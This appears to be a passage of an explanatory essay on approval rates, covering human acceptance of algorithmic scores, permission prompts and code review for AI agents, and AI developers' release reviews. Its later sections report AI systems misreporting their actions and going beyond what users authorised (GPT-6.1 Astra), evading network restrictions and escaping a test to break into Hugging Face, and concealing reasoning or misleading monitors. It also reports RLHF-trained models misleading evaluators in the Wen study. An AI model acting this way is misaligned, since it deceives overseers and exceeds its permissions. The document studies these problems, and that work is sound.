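When officials can accept or override a computer's recommendation, the share they accept is similar to an approval rate. In two European systems that are older than today's AI agents, officials accepted nearly all the software's scores. The software scored every case that officials entered, so filtering before submission can't explain the high acceptance rate.

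Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. An officer enters the answers to a questionnaire, and a fairly simple formula turns them into a score that determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers left the score unchanged 95% of the time, according to a 2014 study cited in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Officials still gave that figure a decade later, in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), reprinted from the New York Times.

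Eticas, which audits algorithms, also writes that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score, which is different from saying that 95% of scores were unchanged. If every officer changed one score in 20, then 95% of scores would be unchanged even though no officer had accepted them all.

Spain's interior ministry dismissed the audit because it rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments since 2007, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The objection is fair for some of the audit's findings about women's experiences, but it doesn't affect the 95% figure, which came from the earlier study.

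Accepting most scores would be reasonable if most were right. The Star reports that 14% of women whom VioGén rated as low risk later reported more harm, as did 8% of those rated as negligible risk. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the victims had received one of those two ratings. To judge the system, we would also need to know what share of all women received those ratings. If most did, many victims would have had low ratings even under a fairly accurate system.

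These outcomes are also better evidence about the formula than about the officers. Officers could raise a score by hand if they saw a greater danger, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. To test the officers' judgement, researchers would need to compare outcomes for women whose scores they raised with outcomes for similar women whose scores they left alone. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, so the 95% describes the earlier system.

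From 2014, Poland's job centres used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. Staff had the final say, but early statistics showed that they overrode it in just under one case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. This was usually because they lacked time to consider the decision, though they also feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned it.

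In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change, so officials don't seem to have accepted the results because they thought highly of the system. An official who thinks a score is useless may still accept it if overriding it takes longer and carries more personal risk.

The Polish rate may also understate how much influence staff had. They had to match people's spoken answers to fixed options, including a list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work. By choosing a different option, they could change the score before it appeared, and the system would then record that they accepted a result they had shaped. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff in some places did adjust decisions to suit the unemployed person. After a constitutional court ruled against the system in 2018, the government moved to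 scrap it by December 2019.

### Could an AI system filter its own requests?

Clarke's defence of the FISA court works best when applications take effort and refusals harm the applicant. A permission prompt takes an AI agent almost no effort, and the agent can try another command after a refusal, so it has little reason to hold any request back. A 97% approval rate under those conditions means that nearly all the commands are harmless or that the reviewer lets harmful ones through, and both are probably true of Claude Code.

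An AI system can still learn what people approve, because developers train it on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This might improve the answers, but it might also just make their flaws harder to notice.

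In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and could run the programs on their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers.

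The training raised people's approval rate for the model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The table covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59% to 35% |
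| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53% to 30% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70% to 52% |

The evaluators tried as hard after the training as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. But the trained models defended wrong answers better, with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program.

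Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answer was correct. Those models improved at the task and misled people far less often, so the problem came mainly from the gap between what people approve and what is right. The audit of the FBI's surveillance applications found a similar gap.

The experiment doesn't establish how large the effect is in current products. The models were small by today's standards, and the evaluators worked under time limits. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They justified this by showing that the reward matched people's verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts matched each other.

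Anthropic designed the auto mode classifier to receive the user's messages and Claude's commands but not Claude's explanations, because a plausible explanation could lead it to approve a bad action. When Anthropic included the explanations and the output of earlier commands in the input, the classifier was worse at detecting actions that went too far. People who review AI work usually see the AI's explanations as well as its actions.

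### Code review when the volume doubles

Much AI-written code later goes through a second kind of approval, in which colleagues normally review a developer's pull request, a proposed change to shared code, before it merges. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

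The company got there in ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

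He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose by two-thirds, from 9% to 15%. The review process changed much more than the merge rate. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

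Good code may need no comment, so an approval without one isn't necessarily careless. But the pattern is worrying under the filing model, in which more requests should be doubtful when they take less effort to make, and the approval rate should fall. If the rate hardly falls, either the extra requests are as good as the old ones or the reviewers have lowered their standards. The merge rate can't show which, and He and colleagues accept that it is weak evidence of quality once the review itself has changed.

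The results after merging are more reassuring. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. But they also warn that these measures miss many defects and that rapid growth in new code makes the share of reversals look smaller. Code that is hard to maintain could take longer than the study period to cause problems.

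Reviewers elsewhere have also given less attention to each line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, about the same share as in early 2024. For pull requests that did show a trace of AI, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. Counting reviews alone would miss most of the decline in attention, because by June 2026 human comments per thousand lines had fallen by 64% for AI-assisted code and by 54% for other code.

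*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from AI agents merged faster than human ones, but that those from four of the five agents received more comments on average. It suggests that reviewers engage more actively with these pull requests. This doesn't necessarily conflict with findings of less engagement, because longer pull requests can attract more comments each and still get fewer per line. Comment counts can also include comments written by software, and at the company He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments.

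*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests with code written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. Contributions from developers with little responsibility for the project went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Earned trust doesn't easily explain this difference, since newcomers would normally get more checking.

### Approving first and correcting later

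The best argument for a high approval rate is that most requests deserve approval. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%, and a reviewer who approves 97% refuses at least 29 harmless commands for each harmful one. If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful commands, they would have to answer about 7,400 prompts to stop one. At five seconds a prompt, that would take about ten hours, which would be worthwhile to save a production database but not a scratch file.

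Users who approve all of an AI's actions in advance may still be supervising it, as experienced users seem to rely more on interrupting it. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% after 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News. Over the same range, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from about 5% to 9%.

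Part of the rise in automatic approval may have little to do with trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) notes that the default setting required approval for every action, so some users may just have changed it to suit their preferences as they learned the product. The most experienced users are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

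Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual. That would make interruption a safeguard, but people also interrupt to add a detail or change their minds. To measure how well interruption prevents harm, researchers could plant a harmful action in a session with automatic approval and record how often users stop it in time.

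Interruption and later correction work best when mistakes are reversible. Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside a project without a check because developers can inspect and undo those edits through version control, which stores earlier versions, but they can't undo a leak of customer data. Later correction also requires someone to review the work, and at the company that doubled its output, nearly a third of pull requests got no human review.

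Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, while still advising people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. As the classifier takes over routine decisions, people will see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them may be serious. People might then examine each prompt as closely as they examine plans, or they might assume that the classifier has already blocked anything dangerous. A planted test with one prompt a day instead of 50 in a session would help show which they do.

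## Approval rates in decisions to train and release AI models

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. OpenAI had built the model, written the standard, run the tests and made the decision. An AI developer usually rules on its own proposals, whereas at the FISA court the government applies and a judge rules.

Developers also publish less about their decisions than the FISA court does. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their procedures at length, but neither says how many models staff put forward, changed or refused. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to publish these numbers either. Outsiders therefore can't calculate an approval rate for new models, and the rate would be hard to interpret even if they could.

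### Who approves a new model

OpenAI's main internal reviewers are its Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the group recommends safeguards, senior executives accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

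The framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards while still developing the model.

OpenAI's board committee gives people outside management a role. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, and executives brief its members on safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI's first framework, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, let the board reverse the executives' decisions.

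Under *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work), and another before external deployment. But the company says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear how many the group sees.

Anthropic's procedure centres on Risk Reports, which assess the risks from its models and explain why the company is going ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the board, must approve a report only in special cases, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One case is when Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk, roughly the claim that its model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Management presumably makes the more routine decisions.

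An outside reviewer must examine the report if two conditions hold. The model must be "highly capable," which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic must judge that it has significantly redacted the report. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval, according to Anthropic's policy log (2026).

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Google DeepMind uses automated tests and specialist teams that try to make its Gemini models misbehave. The company publishes results on content safety and advanced capabilities. These results help outsiders judge the models Google releases, but they do not show how often its reviewers reject one.

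### What developers held back in 2026

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was the closest a major developer came to announcing a refusal in 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and that it sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

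The model had improved in another respect by becoming less likely to give up on difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to make a model persistent while keeping it within its permissions. OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, which might shape later versions of GPT-6.

News outlets disagreed about what to call the decision. Digital Trends wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release, while the Associated Press called it a delay in its headline, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). In November, OpenAI said it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its standards.

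The nearest equivalent at the FISA court is an abandoned draft, which only one of the two official counts includes as a denial. If OpenAI later releases a repaired version under another name, a company count could show one approval and no refusals.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, was more like a modified approval. OpenAI released the model in September but restricted its strongest cyber features to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). It had rated the model Critical because, with the right tools and access, the model could find new security flaws and attack protected systems without human help (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). The restriction therefore addressed the main concern, unlike a reporting duty that a judge adds to a surveillance order.

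With only these two decisions, OpenAI's approval rate depends on how they are counted. It is 100% if the shelved model is left out and a restricted release counts as approved. It falls to 50% if the shelved model counts as refused, and to 0% if, in addition, only a release without changes counts as approved.

Anthropic's non-approvals were mostly delays. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of its next models' pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the models' alignment with human intentions and to guard against theft of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident caused the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if safety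 progress was unsatisfactory in January.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers for detecting misuse. Anthropic still released updates to its Fable and Mythos models on November 9, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter. The same newsletter reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June.

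A developer can also withdraw permission after granting it. On September 20 an OpenAI model in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI had allowed the run to start, so a count of decisions to begin training would include it as an approval.

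The US government also interrupted the deployment of Anthropic's Claude Fable after launch. Fable refused direct requests to hack a server but would fix security flaws in code, and a user could work out from the fixes how to exploit the original flaws. The administration told Anthropic to prevent this before Fable could return. *AI #173* argues that this was impossible because attack and defence require the same skill.

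| Model or decision | What happened | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Release with the strongest cyber features restricted | Modified approval |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release shelved, with work continuing | Withdrawal before a final ruling |
| OpenAI's most capable models | Training paused for 11 days | Suspension after approval |
| Claude Mythos | Release held back from February to June | Delay |
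| Anthropic's next models | Pretraining moved from November to January | Delay |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | General release paused until classifiers improve | Delay |
| Claude Fable | Deployment interrupted by the US government | Suspension by an outside body |

These are only the public cases, and developers choose which decisions to announce. A developer that quietly abandons a model may have reviewed it just as strictly as one that announces a delay. Announcing a delay can also have benefits. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced one, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

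### Why a release rate would mislead

A developer makes few major release decisions. If it had approved 30 models in a row, its true refusal rate could still be about 10%, by the 3/n rule used earlier for Coast's ethics board. At that rate, it would have about a 4% chance of approving 30 in a row (0.9³⁰).

One refusal in 30 decisions would give an observed refusal rate of 3.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 17%, so the true rate would still be very uncertain. To rule out a true refusal rate above 1%, a developer would need about 300 decisions without a refusal, which would take 30 years at ten decisions a year. Its models and standards would change so much in that time that combining the decisions would make little sense. Successive models also share methods and staff, so the decisions aren't independent.

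Most unsuccessful versions of an AI model never reach a formal decision. If a company trains 12 versions, drops ten after tests and submits two, and its executives approve both, the approval rate is 100% for submissions and 17% for versions. But the company may have dropped some of the ten because they were slow or bad at mathematics, so the 17% doesn't measure how strictly it reviewed safety.

Some of the risk from a model can also begin before the company decides whether to release it. ITHome reports that OpenAI's employees can give internally deployed models access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. Refusing external release protects the public from misuse of the model but doesn't undo anything the model has already done inside the company. A full record would need separate approval rates for training, internal use and release.

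Internal use may matter more as the gap between public and unreleased models grows. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that some unreleased models are far more capable than public ones, and that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt they can reliably monitor the unreleased models. The UK government's AI Security Institute finds in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

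Anthropic has introduced a condition that applies at this earlier stage. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. A release rate would not reflect this condition, since the model might reach the public on the same day with or without it.

### Developers as their own filter

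The developers' best defence is that most of the filtering happens during training. Staff can find a fault, change the training and test again, so a model that reaches the final review should already be fairly safe. Kumari describes companies building tests they can use throughout development for this reason. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI still regards full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as a goal to work towards.

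This defence could be right, but a high final approval rate wouldn't confirm it. Suppose 10 of a company's 20 models develop a serious fault. If tests during training catch eight of these and staff fix them, two faulty models reach the final review. If the review stops one of them, it approves 19 of the 20 models (95%), and the company releases one faulty model. If the tests catch nothing and the review stops only one of the ten faulty models, the approval rate is still 95%, but the company releases nine faulty models.

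Clarke's argument implies a high approval rate here, because a developer's staff can see most of the test results the reviewers will use and should rarely submit a model that is bound to fail. But the staff screen models against the company's own standard, and the company can sell more by lowering it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's postponed launches "costly delays."

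Lawsuits and lost trust also give a developer a reason to stop dangerous models before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described that incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The standard a company sets to avoid these consequences may differ from the one in its safety policy.

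The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is good evidence that OpenAI's review could change an outcome, since the company gave up a planned product launch. But it came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to be cautious. The first count of the FISA court's changes had the same weakness because it covered the months after the 2013 leaks. Jain's public explanation was about the test results, so it is also unclear how much the advisory group contributed. An advisory group of company leaders may find it as hard to oppose a launch as directors do to oppose a chief executive.

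### When the applicant can change the standard

AI developers can rewrite their own policies, whereas the government can't rewrite the statute when its application to the FISA court is too weak. Anthropic's log lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026.

The largest revision, in February 2026, changed what happens when safeguards aren't ready. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion of the change, quotes an earlier description of such commitments, under which a company would delay development or deployment, if necessary, until its safeguards were in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. GovAI explains that Anthropic can now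 decide to proceed even when a Risk Report describes the risk from the whole industry as unacceptably high.

A model that would have failed the old policy could therefore pass the new one, and the approval rate would be 100% both before and after the change. Anthropic might reply that a pause by one company doesn't help much if a less careful rival takes the lead. That is a serious argument for changing the policy, but after the change, an approval no longer implies that the safeguards would have met the old rules.

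Some revisions strengthen oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. But in October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed some evaluations three days late, then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The company argued that the longer interval would prevent rushed work, which is plausible, but the change also meant that the same delay would no longer break the rules. Anthropic marks the changes in most new versions, so outsiders can at least judge each one.

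In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after GPT-6 Astra came close to the framework's Critical cyber threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The timing invites suspicion, although OpenAI also introduced new monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs.

### Evidence from the models under review

AI systems now produce some of the evidence reviewers rely on. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training environment to test the restrictions. OpenAI's monitoring also depends partly on a model's written reasoning, which may show a plan to cheat, but reviewers lose that warning if the model leaves the plan out.

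Axios reported, according to Business Standard, that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. The report relies on unnamed sources, so it's hard to tell how common this is. But Wen and colleagues found that training on people's approval can produce convincing wrong answers, so reviewers have reason to want other evidence before accepting a model's explanation. OpenAI says it measures how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour during training and before deployment.

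Even honestly reported evidence may not settle whether a model crosses a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that the question required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Constantin reports that by November Anthropic had concluded that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. Anthropic had revised its policy and clarified the definition in between, so comparing the two conclusions doesn't show when its models crossed a fixed threshold.

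Faster research may leave reviewers less time to assess each new model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. If reviewers work no faster than before, each model gets less scrutiny, but the approval rate could stay the same.

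### What outside evaluators could verify

METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can check more than a company's finished reports. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run, so nobody can confirm the delay. It concedes that the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Evaluators inside the company could make such delays possible to confirm by recording planned dates before anyone decides to change them.

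OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside groups for fairly narrow tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish its findings.

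Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access," but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they got less. According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, only two of the evaluator groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

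Evaluators studying approval rates would benefit most from access to a dated record of every model that staff considered for internal use or release. They could compare the first version with the one the company approved, check whether internal use began before the review, and find out why staff dropped the others. They could publish the totals without revealing technical secrets. Test results alone wouldn't be enough, since staff might have stopped testing a version once it looked bad.

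An outside group could also test the release review by submitting a model with a known fault, such as a tendency to misreport its actions, without telling the reviewers which model it was. If the reviewers approved it, they would have missed an important fault, whatever their approval rate for real models. According to Kumari, OpenAI has already tested its monitoring systems in a similar way, using recorded and simulated incidents that included attempts by AI agents to disable those systems.

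Outsiders can verify a developer's safety claims without having the power to refuse a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims, controls on internal deployment and a power to stop. Amodei has asked the US Congress for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for rules that would block training or deployment when safety hasn't kept pace with a model's capabilities. Under such a law, developers couldn't rewrite the reviewer's standard, but they would probably learn what the reviewer would accept before they applied.
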